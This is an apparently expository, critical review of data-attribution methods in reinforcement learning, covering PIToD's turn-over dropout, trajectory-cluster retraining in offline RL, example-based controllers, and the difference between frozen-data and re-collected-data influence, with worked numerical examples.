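Hiraoka and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that gradients from a group do not affect its flipped part. One assumption is that an update on group $i$ does not change the blocks that $\mathbf m_i$ switches off. This holds by design because those blocks do not affect the loss, so their gradient is zero.

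It is not enough on its own, because the switched-off blocks also train on other groups, and the targets for those updates may contain information from group $i$. The second assumption rules this out: the influence of all other experiences on each group's masked network is taken to be negligible, as though only that group had trained it.

This assumption cannot hold even approximately with 20 blocks, because each block trains on about half of the groups, or 150 of 300, and they cannot all dominate it. If it held, each masked network would have learned from only 5,000 experiences, and the agent would lose most of the benefit of a large buffer. The proof therefore adds little to what the masks already guarantee, which is that group $i$ has no *direct* effect on its flipped blocks.

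An example with four blocks, A to D, is enough to trace the indirect effects. Each network averages the outputs of its active blocks, and every block initially outputs a value of 10 for the long stride. Group 1 trains A and B, so its flipped network consists of C and D. Group 2 trains B and C.

Suppose group 1 contains the stumble, with a target of 5.95, and group 2 contains a successful attempt at the same stride, with a target of 10. Group 1 pulls B down. Group 2 can then reach its target only if C rises to compensate. Training on both until the errors vanish gives

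$$A = 4.6, \quad B = 7.3, \quad C = 12.7, \quad D = 10.$$

The stumble moved block C's value away from 10, even though block C never trained on it. The flipped network gives the stride a value of 11.35 and the full network gives it 8.65, so the estimated influence is $+2.70$. Retraining without group 1 would give a value of 10, so the true influence is $+1.35$ and the leak has doubled the estimate. The same leak can occur in supervised learning whenever two examples share part of a network.

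Bootstrapped targets open another route, which is specific to RL. Suppose group 2 instead contains the step *before* the stride, with a reward of 1. Group 1 alone lowers A and B to 5.95. Once the target network has caught up, the target for group 2 is

$$1 + 0.99 \times \frac{5.95 + 10}{2} \approx 8.90,$$

compared with 10.90 if the stumble had never happened. Block C learns this lower target and so takes on half of the stumble's full effect on the earlier step, which would be $0.99 \times 4.05 \approx 4.01$. In this case the leak makes the estimated influence too small. The masked policy opens a similar route, because shared blocks help to choose the next action in each target.

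Giving each block its own prediction error, target and policy would close these routes. A block's parameters would then depend only on the groups that train it, as long as the stored data stayed the same. However, each block would have to learn alone from half of the data. Group 1 would also still affect later data, because the full policy, including A and B, chooses the actions that fill the buffer.

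### A comparison with exact replay

If an agent stores its Q-values in a table, an experience can be removed without any of its influence leaking through the targets. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) logged every update of a Q-learning agent that drove a simulated car. They then deleted chosen updates and replayed the rest in order, recomputing each target from the new table. In one case, they deleted the update from a time when the agent drove straight on at a junction and left the road. This raised the Q-value of driving straight from 32.53 to 41.65, and the agent then preferred it to braking and steering left.

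Irfan and colleagues searched for small groups of such bad experiences behind 47 decisions. In 46 cases, deleting a group or removing its penalties made the agent choose the alternative it had rejected. In 15 of these, about a third, the bad experiences occurred in the state the rejected action led to, so they could affect the decision only through a later target. In PIToD, effects of this kind can leak into the flipped blocks.

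The size of the leak in a deep agent is unknown, but tables offer a controlled way to measure it. One could replace PIToD's 20 blocks with 20 tables, train them with group masks on a fixed log, and compare the scores with exact replay of the same masked updates. Because the log would stay fixed in both cases, the comparison would exclude any change in how the agent explores.

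## Tests of turn-over dropout on simulated robots

In their RLJ paper, Hiraoka and colleagues tested PIToD on four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. They first checked the signs of its scores and how long the scores took to compute, then used them to repair agents that had learned badly.

### The sign test

The first test used self-influence. Training on a group of experiences should reduce the group's own TD errors, so the flipped network, which did not train on the group, should have larger errors on it than the masked network. Training should also lead the policy to choose actions with higher Q-values in the group's states, so the flipped policy should choose actions with lower Q-values than the masked policy does. Hiraoka and colleagues counted how often each difference had the expected sign, which random scores would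 have half the time. The share was above 0.9 for the Q-function on all four robots, and for the policy it ranged from above 0.7 to above 0.9 across the robots.

This test confirms that the masks keep the direct effect of a group out of its flipped network, but it is weak because it doesn't take the size of the scores into account. A group that changes its own squared error by 0.01 counts as much as one that changes it by 10, so the scores could rank these two groups in the wrong order and still pass. Self-influence is also the easiest case for PIToD, and the test doesn't cover influence on the return, where noise from overlapping masks is a much bigger problem.

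### Computing time

PIToD took about $1.4 \times 10^5$ seconds, or 39 hours, for the Humanoid. Hiraoka and colleagues estimate that leaving out each group in turn and retraining would take about $4 \times 10^7$ seconds, or 15 months. That is about 286 times as long, which is close to the number of groups in a run of 1.5 million steps, as expected if computing the scores adds little to the time for a single training run.

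The 15-month figure is an extrapolation. Hiraoka and colleagues did not retrain any agent without a group of experiences, so how closely PIToD's scores match leave-one-out influence is unknown.

A partial check looks feasible. It could consist of retraining without each of ten groups of experiences, using five random seeds per group, plus five runs with all the data. At 39 hours each, these 55 runs would take about 18 days on the five graphics cards in the researchers' machine, if each card handles one run at a time. Starting each run from a copy of the agent saved just before the deleted group enters the buffer would shorten this. The retrained agents should learn from the original log, because the masks don't capture how each experience also shapes the data collected later, an effect described in *A Snapshot of Influence*.

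### Older experiences and the primacy bias

As training went on, older experiences gained self-influence in the Q-function. This fits the *primacy bias*, a tendency of deep RL agents to overfit their first experiences and learn too little from later ones. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed an extreme case with Soft Actor-Critic on a simulated four-legged runner. They let the agent collect 100 experiences, trained it on them for 100,000 updates, and then resumed normal training at one update per step. After almost a million new experiences, the agent had not recovered. Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, didn't help at any of the 11 strengths they tried.

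That training setup is artificial, but heavy reuse of data has a similar effect. Nikishin and colleagues varied the number of updates per step and compared ordinary agents with agents whose networks they reset to random weights every 200,000 steps. The reset agents kept their replay buffers. The scores below are interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results) over ten tasks with ten runs each.

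| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets seem to do some harm at one update per step, although the confidence intervals overlap. With more updates, the ordinary agents get steadily worse while the reset agents keep performing well. Hiraoka and colleagues' agents make four updates per step, which falls between the first two rows, so their primacy bias is probably mild at most.

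The growth in self-influence is only weak evidence of such a bias. The agent has replayed older experiences far more often, which is enough to make the network fit them more closely, and a close fit need not be harmful. The experiences that worsened the bias of the Q-function also tended to be old, especially for the Humanoid, and this is more direct evidence of harm. But the scores behind this result are noisy, because they depend on comparing a whole network with a random half of it.

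Even if the old groups did make the Q-function worse, removing them would not necessarily improve the buffer. Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent at nine updates per step, which performed poorly, and then gave its buffer to a fresh agent with the same settings. The fresh agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the data were good enough, but the first agent could no longer learn from them. In another experiment, with an agent that learns from images, they emptied the buffer at each reset, and the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

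A negative score for an old group may therefore reflect how long the network trained on it. In that case, it would be better to reset the network and keep the group. A group's content can still matter, though. In each of Hiraoka and colleagues' runs, the first group consists entirely of random actions because the agent acts at random for its first 5,000 steps.

### Repairing weak agents

To repair a policy, Hiraoka and colleagues paused every 50,000 steps and measured the policy's return under each group's flipped mask. If the highest return beat the full policy's, they evaluated the policy with that mask. They interpret this as deleting the group that did the most harm. They repaired the Q-function the same way, but chose the mask with the lowest bias.

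They applied both repairs in all ten training runs per robot. For the policy, their main results cover the two runs with the lowest returns, and for the Q-function, the two with the highest bias. The average return of the two low-return runs rose from about 1,000 to over 3,000 in Hopper and also improved clearly in Walker2d. The bias of the Q-function fell in Ant and Humanoid, and late in training the Humanoid figure went from about 30 to about 20. The printed formula sums the relative gaps over all steps of an episode, so for an episode of 1,000 steps this would be a reduction from 3% to 2% per step.

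Measuring the returns took up to three million extra steps in the environment, which is a lot for a physical robot. That is twice as many as the longest training runs used, so the same number of steps would be enough for two new runs. If one run in five turns out as badly as the two that Hiraoka and colleagues selected, both new runs would be that bad only 4% of the time. Someone who just wants a good policy may do better to start again. The reason to use PIToD would then have to be that it explains what went wrong.

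Hiraoka and colleagues report that some of the experiences that lowered the return in Hopper involved stumbling or falling, and they provide a video of one example. This is plausible, but a weak Hopper agent probably stumbles in most of its groups of experiences. To show that the scores identify stumbles, one would need to compare how often stumbles occur in the flagged groups and in randomly chosen ones.

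### Choosing the best of many half-networks

The repair could also work without finding any harmful data. Each flipped mask switches on a random set of about half the policy's 20 blocks. Some sets will perform better than others because they have more blocks or contain blocks that happened to learn a better gait, which is unrelated to the group each set leaves out. Testing hundreds of masks and keeping the best will therefore raise the return even if no group affects it.

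The rise could be large. If the returns of 300 half-networks follow a normal distribution, the best will be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean on average. With a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 700, the best return would be about 3,000, which is roughly the improvement in Hopper. A spread of that size is plausible because an episode in Hopper ends when the robot falls, and a small difference in balance can determine whether it earns rewards for a few hundred steps or a thousand.

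One could separate the two explanations with a simple control that draws as many new random masks as there are groups, measures the return under each, and keeps the best. These masks would produce the same variety of half-networks, but none would correspond to a deleted group. If the best new mask raised the return as much as the mask chosen with PIToD did, the improvement would not be due to the data. Hiraoka and colleagues do not report such a control.

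Measurement noise adds to the problem. A run of 1.5 million steps has 30 scoring rounds, with ten groups in the first and 300 in the last, for a total of 4,650 scores. Three million steps leave about 645 steps for each score, less than one full episode of 1,000 steps. Many scores therefore probably come from a single episode, and the highest of several hundred such scores is likely to be partly due to luck. The algorithm evaluates the selected policy again. If it uses new episodes, this removes the luck from the reported return, but the real differences between half-networks remain.

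Hiraoka and colleagues also examined the correlations between different groups' scores across the ten runs. For the return and the bias, the average correlation fell to about zero early in training. This would happen if every group had its own separate effect or if all the scores were noise. When they lowered the dropout rate in Hopper from 0.5 towards 0.05, the correlation for the return increased. This is likely because, at a rate of 0.05, a flipped mask keeps only one of the 20 blocks on average and about 36% of flipped masks keep none, so many groups have the same flipped network.

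Training two agents on the same stored data with different random masks would be more informative. If the scores measure something about the data, the same groups should come out as harmful both times. This needs only one extra training run and would show whether the scores are repeatable. Repeatable scores could still be wrong, because leaks between groups could cause the same error in both runs.

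### Planted experiences with reversed rewards

In another experiment, Hiraoka and colleagues knew in advance which data were bad. They trained agents on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots, and halfway through training they added 5,000 bad experiences, as many as one group contains. They had multiplied the reward of each by $-100$, so a step that should have earned 0.5 was recorded as earning $-50$.

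PIToD estimated that these experiences strongly influenced how well the Q-function fitted its targets in seven of the eight tasks, all except the running humanoid. It is reassuring that the method detects such an obvious fault, but sorting the buffer by reward size, or by the TD errors that prioritized replay already computes, would have found it too. A harder test would use faults that don't stand out in a single number, such as plausible rewards attached to the wrong actions.

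Surprisingly, the planted experiences scored as strongly *helpful* on bias, as if the reversed rewards had made the Q-function more accurate. After the planting, other experiences began to have a negative influence. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the planted data interfere with learning from the rest, which might explain the negative scores but not the positive one.

The masks themselves may be responsible. Suppose the correct value of a stride is 10 and the planted group pulls the average output of its ten blocks down to 4. A typical genuine group trains five of those blocks and five of the others. To reach its target of 10, it has to push the other ten blocks up to an average of 16:

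$$\frac{5 \times 4 + 5 \times 16}{10} = 10.$$

The full network then gives the correct value of 10, because the errors in its two halves cancel. The flipped network contains only the compensating blocks, so it gives 16. The bias is 6 without the planted group's blocks and 0 with all of them, so under this method the planted group appears to have reduced the bias. An agent retrained without the planted data would also have given 10, which means the group's true influence is zero.

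Alternatively, the Q-function may already have been overestimating before the planting. The large negative rewards would then have lowered its values and might really have reduced the bias. Retraining without the planted group would distinguish between these explanations, and here that requires deleting only one group per task.

The positive scores also affect how to interpret the repairs. In six of the eight tasks, the repair clearly reduced the bias of the Q-function. But the repair removes the group with the most harmful score, so where the planted group scored as helpful, the bias must have fallen after a different group was removed, with the known fault still in place. The planted data may have made that other group harmful, which would fit Hiraoka and colleagues' hypothesis, but choosing the best of many half-networks would also reduce the bias. The policy repair improved the return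 most in a task with a swimming fish, but Hiraoka and colleagues don't report whether it removed the planted group there.

### Variants with DroQ and with periodic resets

Hiraoka and colleagues repeated the repairs with two other kinds of agent. One was DroQ, a version of Soft Actor-Critic that adds layer normalization and a small amount of ordinary dropout to the Q-function. For the PIToD version, they kept the group masks and added ordinary dropout at a 1% rate after each layer of weights. The repairs again raised the return of weak runs, most clearly in Hopper, and reduced the bias of the Q-function, most clearly in Humanoid. Some of the experiences that harmed the Humanoid's return involved wobbly movements.

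The other variant resets the Q-function and the policy every 100,000 steps, following Nikishin and colleagues. Repairing the policy raised the return on all four robots, a more consistent improvement than with the original PIToD agents. Repairing the Q-function helped only in Ant and Walker2d, and only in the first ten epochs (about 50,000 steps).

Resets change what the scores measure, because after a reset an old experience can affect the new network only through later replays and through the data that earlier networks collected. If the last reset came at step 1,400,000, an experience from step 15,000 will have been replayed about 71 times between the reset and step 1,500,000, compared with about 10 times for one from step 1,485,000. That is a factor of 7, compared with about 460 without resets. If the high self-influence of old experiences comes mainly from repeated replay, it should therefore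 be much weaker in agents with resets. Comparing agents with and without resets at the same age would be a good test of that explanation.

The larger gains in return may have a simpler cause. A network that has trained only briefly since its last reset is often weak, and its random halves probably differ more than those of a mature network, so selecting among them can raise return more. The success with resets shows that the repair works with more than one algorithm, but without the random-mask control it doesn't strengthen the case that some experiences are harmful.

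### How the masks change the agent

All of these results come from agents trained with masks, which can make learning worse. Nikishin and colleagues found that ordinary dropout reduced the interquartile mean of Soft Actor-Critic from 501 to 219, even though they tried two dropout rates and three numbers of updates per step and reported the best result. For their image-based agent, the score fell from 569 to 492. PIToD drops whole blocks and uses the same mask each time it trains on a group, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they are a reason to check how much performance its agents lose.

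The loss matters for the repairs because some runs may have been weak because of the masks. If so, choosing a better half-network would partly undo a problem that PIToD had introduced. The Hopper test compares a PIToD agent before and after repair, so it does not show whether an ordinary Soft Actor-Critic agent of the same size would have reached a return of 3,000 without repair.

A fairer test would use PIToD only to choose the data. Researchers would delete the groups in a stored buffer that PIToD marks as harmful, train ordinary agents on the rest, and compare them with agents trained after deleting the same number of groups at random. Kobayashi and colleagues did this with film reviews and obtained a small improvement in an ordinary classifier. For an RL agent, this procedure would avoid both the choice among half-networks and the effect of the masks on the final policy.

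## Attributing decisions to whole trajectories in offline reinforcement learning

Deleting part of a dataset and training ordinary agents on the rest is simplest in *offline reinforcement learning*, where the agent never adds to the data. Another source, such as a hospital or an earlier agent, fills the buffer in advance, and the new agent learns from it without acting in the environment. Removing one trajectory therefore leaves the others unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* classes Action Shapley, which values data for training a world model (a learned simulator), as an offline method for the same reason.

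*Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Abolfazli, Palmer and Kudenko, 2022) describes *extrapolation error*, a difficulty particular to offline learning. Suppose the critic gives a value of 50 to a huge leap that is not in the buffer. An agent that could act in the environment would try the leap, fall, and lower the estimate. An offline agent never gets that correction, so its policy moves towards the leap and the value of 50 enters the targets of earlier steps.

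Offline algorithms therefore keep the agent close to the data. BCQ restricts the agent to actions that are likely in the dataset. CQL lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions and raises those of recorded ones, while TD3+BC penalises distance from the recorded actions. Without such a safeguard, deleting data can change an agent's behaviour simply because the critic has to extrapolate more.

### Retraining without one cluster

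Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, look for the smallest set of trajectories whose removal from the training data would change a given decision. They cannot test every set, so they group the trajectories into clusters and retrain the agent once without each cluster.

First, a sequence model trained on such data reads each trajectory and outputs a vector for every observation, action and reward. The average of these vectors represents the trajectory. For trajectory $j$ with $T$ steps,

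$$t_j = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(e^{o}_{k,j} + e^{a}_{k,j} + e^{r}_{k,j}\right).$$

X-means, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself, then groups similar vectors. For each cluster $j$, the researchers train a policy $\pi_{-j}$ on all the other data, with the same algorithm, settings and initial weights as the original policy $\pi$. To explain the decision in state $s$, they find the clusters whose removal changes the action most:

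$$K(s) = \arg\max_j\; \text{dist}\left(\pi(s), \pi_{-j}(s)\right).$$

With discrete actions, several clusters often tie. The method breaks the tie by choosing the cluster whose removal changes the dataset least. For this it condenses each dataset into one vector of positive numbers that sum to 1,

$$d = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{M\tau}\sum_i t_i\right),$$

where $M$ and $\tau$ are constants, and attributes the decision to

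$$c(s) = \arg\min_{j \in K(s)} W(d, d_{-j}).$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of movement that turns one distribution into the other.

A small distance does not always mean that few trajectories are missing. Suppose 80 of 100 trajectories have the vector $(1,1)$, ten have $(2,0)$ and ten have $(0,2)$. With $M = 100$ and $\tau = 1$, the full dataset gives $d = (0.5, 0.5)$. Removing the 80 trajectories at $(1,1)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ again, a distance of zero, while removing the ten at $(2,0)$ gives $(0.45, 0.55)$. If both removals changed the action equally, the method would attribute the decision to the 80 trajectories, even though removing only ten was enough to change it.

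### Results in a grid world, Seaquest and HalfCheetah

The grid world has goals worth $+1$, lava worth $-1$, and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. In Seaquest, an Atari game, the player steers a submarine that fights enemies and must surface for oxygen. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. The values below are each agent's own estimate of its return from the start.

| | Grid world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah |
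|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 60 | 717, cut into 30-step pieces | 1,000, cut into 25-step pieces |
| Clusters | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Value with all data | 0.3061 | 86.0 | 131.5 |
| Lowest value after a removal | 0.2857 | 3.0 | 83.6 |
| Highest value after a removal | 0.3057 | 89.2 | 138.8 |

Deshmukh and colleagues write that the agent trained on all the data matches or beats the others in every environment, but their numbers support this only in the grid world. Removing a cluster raised the value in three cases in HalfCheetah and two in Seaquest. The method had attributed more decisions to those two Seaquest clusters than to any others, 31% and 26%.

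One of these two clusters shows the submarine bursting after a collision. Deleting such scenes might make the agent play better, or it might only make its critic overestimate the value of collisions. Scores from actual play would distinguish these possibilities. The second is a concern because the researchers trained these agents with versions of Soft Actor-Critic, which has no safeguard against extrapolation error.

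The Seaquest policies also differ far too much from one another. Removing any one cluster changed the action in 90 to 94% of states. Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so two uniformly random policies would differ in 94% of states. A second agent trained on all the data with a different random seed would provide the missing baseline. If it also disagreed with the original in 90% of states, the changes would provide almost no evidence about the influence of the deleted clusters.

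When nearly every removal changes the action, the tie-break has a large effect, and the shares of attributed decisions in Seaquest follow the order of data distance almost exactly. But the sizes of the shares are hard to reconcile with the formulas. If the action distance recorded only "same" or "different", the cluster with the smallest data distance would be chosen whenever its removal changed the action. That happens 93% of the time, but the cluster's share is only 31%. The researchers may have used a finer distance between actions, which the formula allows.

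The researchers repeated the Seaquest analysis with BCQ and got similar shares, 32% and 24% for the same two clusters, which they regard as evidence that the method is reliable across algorithms. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the data distances don't depend on the agent. The printed shares of changed actions are also identical to four decimal places for all eight clusters, which is very unlikely for two different algorithms and is probably a copying error. The value estimates agree much less. Removing the cluster that mattered most to Soft Actor-Critic lowered that agent's value estimate by 97% but BCQ's by only 19%. With BCQ, however, every removal did lower the estimate, as the researchers expected.

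The grid-world results are easier to trust, since each removal changed only 2 to 14% of decisions. Removing the trajectories that fall into lava changed 14% of decisions, as many as any other removal, but the method never attributed a decision to them because of its tie-break: their removal shifts the dataset vector too far. The attribution shares are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from only eight decisions.

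Some of the trajectories shown as explanations lie far from the state in question. In one case, the agent moves right from a cell that only one of the three displayed trajectories passes through. Distant trajectories could plausibly influence the decision, since values spread from state to state through the critic's targets. However, the method chooses the three from the attributed cluster by how well they match the current situation, and doesn't test whether removing those three would change the decision.

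### Human judgements and two replications

In a study of the explanations, ten people who knew the grid world well were asked to pick the trajectory that best explained a move. They chose one from the attributed cluster 70% of the time. When they could select several, nine of the ten on average selected one of the two attributed trajectories, but they selected the other about as often as a random trajectory.

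Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the 70% as good alignment with human understanding, and the remaining 30% as human error that shows why attribution tools are needed. Under this interpretation, no result could have counted against the method. A better test would be to have people predict how the agent will behave after a cluster is removed, then compare their predictions with the retrained policy's behavior.

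Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) examined four claims from *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* in a reproducibility study. They had the original code only for the grid world, so they rebuilt the code for the other experiments.

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Training on fewer trajectories lowers the start value | Held in part |
| Trajectories in a cluster share a high-level pattern | Held in part |
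| Distant trajectories influence decisions | Held in part |
| People correctly identify the attributed trajectories | Not supported |

The first claim held in Breakout, which Deshmukh and colleagues had covered in an appendix, but failed in HalfCheetah and in Q*bert, which the replication added. The training runs were very short, so the claim may have failed partly because the agents had learned little from any of the data. Still, the HalfCheetah result fits the original numbers, where three of ten removals raised the value. For the second claim, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried other encoders and DBSCAN, which forms clusters from densely packed points. For the third, they replaced a few hand-picked examples with a measure of distance. Their own human study had 20 participants.

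Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in a separate replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, judging the method effective in all three original environments. However, their participants found the explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments, where people would most need help.

### Attributing decisions to segments

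Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that attributing a decision to a whole trajectory does not show which part mattered, since a long trajectory can contain a good start, a mistake and a recovery. This objection applies less to Seaquest and HalfCheetah than to the grid world, because Deshmukh and colleagues had already cut the longer trajectories into pieces of fixed length. These pieces can still begin in the middle of one behaviour and end in the middle of another.

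Rishav and colleagues let the boundaries follow the behaviour. A network reads a sequence of states and actions and replaces its internal vector at each step with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 16 to 128 vectors. A second network must predict the next states from these codes, so the codes have to capture what the agent is doing. The researchers then link codes in a graph and divide it into groups, each of which counts as one behaviour. The link between codes $c_i$ and $c_j$ has the weight

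$$w_{ij} = \text{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda\,\lVert c_i - c_j\rVert^2,$$

where the first term is how often one code follows the other. As printed, the second term links *dissimilar* codes more strongly, the opposite of its stated purpose, so the sign is probably a mistake.

In HalfCheetah this yields ten behaviours, including preparing to jump, leaping, and falling with a recovery. For each behaviour $k$, the researchers train a separate model to imitate its segments. They attribute an action $a$ to the behaviour whose model comes closest to it:

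$$k^* = \arg\min_k \frac{1}{D}\lVert a - \hat a_k\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat a_k$ is the action that model $k$ predicts and $D$ is the number of action dimensions. For discrete actions they compare probabilities instead.

This method attributes decisions by resemblance, without deletion or retraining. If an agent turns away from lava because its data include many falls into lava, the closest imitation model will be one trained on segments of turning away. A model trained on the falls would walk straight in. The method would then attribute nothing to the experiences that taught the agent to turn. Rishav and colleagues say their attributions are highly accurate, but they illustrate this with examples instead of measuring it. They also chose $\lambda$ to make the clusters easy to interpret, but several still have labels such as "exploration variety" or "transition stage".

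*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applies deletion to 20-step segments, for agents that balance two objectives. The method records episodes from a trained agent, clusters the segments, and trains smaller agents with and without each cluster. For a HalfCheetah agent that weighs speed and energy saving equally, removing a cluster of short, slow hops raised the speed score from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the energy score from 2,129 to 1,813. Removing a cluster of long, fast strides had the opposite effect. These results are more convincing than changes in an agent's own value estimates, because they are returns from actual runs and the video clips match the direction of the changes.

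The smaller agents do not always resemble the original agent they are used to explain. For a simulated swimmer trained with an objective that put most of the weight on saving energy, the small agent trained on all the segments scored 36% higher on speed than the original agent. Removing segments never changed that score by more than 28%.

### What depends on the clusters

Removing one cluster at a time takes 8 retrainings in Seaquest and 10 in HalfCheetah, compared with 717 and 1,000 for removing one trajectory at a time. The compute saved could be used to repeat the runs with different random seeds.

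Removing a cluster can also have a measurable effect, partly because the clusters are so big. If each HalfCheetah trajectory has the usual 1,000 steps, an average cluster contains about 100,000 experiences, 20 times as many as a group in PIToD. Helpful and harmful experiences within a cluster may cancel out, but each cluster collects similar behaviour from the whole dataset, which PIToD's groups do not. However, *Know your Trajectory* (2025) notes that the clusters can be hard to interpret.

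The number of clusters can also change the estimated influence. In the buffer with 100 identical stumbles and uniform sampling, removing all the copies changes the Q-value by 3.56. If the algorithm splits the copies into two clusters of 50, removing either one halves the number of replays from 20 to 10 and changes the Q-value by only about 0.92. This masking can make a very important behaviour look unimportant if the algorithm divides it among too many clusters.

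The encoder determines which experiences count as similar. Two 25-step segments may show the same stride and land in one cluster even if one runner falls just after its segment ends, a difference that is crucial for the critic. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on both the encoder and the clustering, and they found visibly separate groups of segments inside a single cluster for a four-legged robot. Repeating the analysis with several encoders and numbers of clusters would show which attributions hold across these choices, but each choice would require another set of retrainings.

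### Policies that decide by example

Attribution can also be part of how a policy makes its decisions. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a controller that values each possible action by comparing it with stored examples. It first trains a network to predict returns, with a linear final layer. Let $b(s,a)$ be the vector that enters this layer. For a new state, the controller samples about 100 actions and tries to write the vector of each as a weighted average of a few stored ones. Because the final layer is linear, the same weights apply to the returns:

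$$b(s,a) \approx \sum_c w_c\, b(s_c,a_c), \qquad \hat v(s,a) = \sum_c w_c\, v_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1,$$

with no negative weights. Here $v_c$ is the return recorded after example $c$. If three examples have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and returns of 10, 8 and 2, the action's value is $5 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 7.8$, and each example's contribution is visible. The controller discards the actions that the stored examples match worst, then picks the one with the highest value.

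In a pendulum task with 100,000 stored steps, this controller scored $-1.39$, compared with $-1.5$ for the best black-box method and $-557$ for copying the nearest neighbour. Without the discarding step, its score fell from $-1.25$ to $-853$ in a test with 300,000 steps. In a maze, the controller combined trajectories from four experts, none of whom had travelled the full route. The maze also provided direct evidence that the stored examples affect the controller's decisions. The controller took one expert's route more often when the researchers repeated that expert's trajectories up to four times, and took the other route more often when they thinned those trajectories out.

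The weights are still not leave-one-out influences, because a near-duplicate can take over a deleted example's weight. The weights also omit each stored example's effect on training the network that produces $b$.

Abolfazli and colleagues use a learned score to choose training data for a robot that differs from the one that produced the data. They had a million experiences from a simulated robot and 10,000 from a version with a different torso mass and floor friction. A network gives each experience in the large dataset a score between 0 and 1. It learns from a reward that rises as a batch of 200 experiences becomes more similar to the small dataset:

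$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{batch}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{target}}\right)},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. Experiences that score below 0.1 are left out, and BCQ trains on the rest.

When the comparison used only states, the filtered agents beat BCQ, CQL and TD3+BC on all four altered robots. When it used states, actions and next states, they lost to CQL on Hopper and to TD3+BC on Walker2d. In a further test on one altered Walker2d, removing low-scoring experiences improved the return and removing high-scoring ones reduced it sharply, so the ranking contains useful information.

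This method doesn't require retraining for each experience, but its scores measure similarity to the new robot's data without using the environment's rewards. The experiments were unlikely to expose this weakness, because fully trained agents collected both datasets and most of the recorded behaviour was probably good. In a buffer that mixes skilled walking with falls, a fall that looks the same on both robots could score as highly as a good stride.

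## Keeping later data fixed or collecting it again

Deleting a trajectory from an offline dataset does not change the other trajectories. But if an agent collects its own data, removing an experience would change the later ones, because each experience changes the policy, which chooses the actions that produce the next experiences.

Suppose a robot that walks with short strides takes one long stride that happens to go well. Its policy shifts, and it tries fifty more long strides, most of which end in a fall. One way to measure the influence of the lucky stride is to delete it and retrain on everything else in the log. The retrained agent still learns from the later falls that long strides are bad, so it ends up much like the original, and the measured influence is close to zero. The other way is to delete the lucky stride and let the robot continue collecting data from that point. It may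 never try another long stride, in which case the falls never happen and it spends those attempts practising short strides.

The first measurement gives the *frozen-data influence*, the effect of removing an experience while keeping all later training data the same. The second gives the *re-collected-data influence*, the effect of removing the experience and letting the changed agent collect its own later data. Knowing how a live training run would have turned out without the experience requires the re-collected-data influence.

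The methods of Gottesman, Deshmukh, Irfan, Hiraoka and their colleagues all keep later data fixed, but this is harmless for only some of them.

| Method | Where the later data come from | Do the two influences differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on off-policy value estimates | There are none, since the batch is complete | No |
| Retraining without a cluster of offline trajectories | There are none | No |
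| Exact replay of a Q-table's updates | The original agent's log | Yes |
| Turn-over dropout (PIToD) | The full policy, which trained on the removed group | Yes |

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring PPO's records only within the round that uses them, when the batch is already complete. They warn that ignoring the records' effect on later data may cause errors to grow exponentially over many rounds.

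### Splitting the influence into two terms

Amit Kiran Rege gives the distinction a precise form in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*. Let $e$ have the weight $1+\epsilon$ in its own update, so that $\epsilon = -1$ means the agent sees $e$ but does not learn from it. Let $c$ be one possible continuation, meaning all the data that training collects after $e$. Write $Q_\epsilon(c)$ for the probability of that continuation and $F_\epsilon(c)$ for the final result, such as the return, of an agent that has learned from it. The expected result is the sum of $Q_\epsilon(c)F_\epsilon(c)$ over all continuations, and the product rule splits its rate of change at $\epsilon = 0$ into two terms:

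$$\underbrace{\sum_c Q_0(c)\,\dot F(c)}_{\text{frozen data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F_0(c)}_{\text{changed data}}.$$

The dots denote rates of change with respect to $\epsilon$. The first term is the frozen-data influence, averaged over all possible continuations. The second term corrects for the change in what the agent is likely to collect. It is zero if $e$ does not alter the probability of any continuation, or if every continuation leads to the same result. A positive total means that more weight on $e$ raises the result, so when the result is a return, the total has the opposite sign to the leave-one-out influence.

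### A bandit with two rounds

Rege proves that the two influences can have opposite signs, using a learner that chooses between two arms, each of which pays 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing arm 1. After a reward $R$, the learner updates

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;\leftarrow\; \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \eta R \times \begin{cases} 1/p & \text{after arm 1,}\\ -1/(1-p) & \text{after arm 0.}\end{cases}$$

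Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm gives a rarely chosen arm a larger update when it pays.

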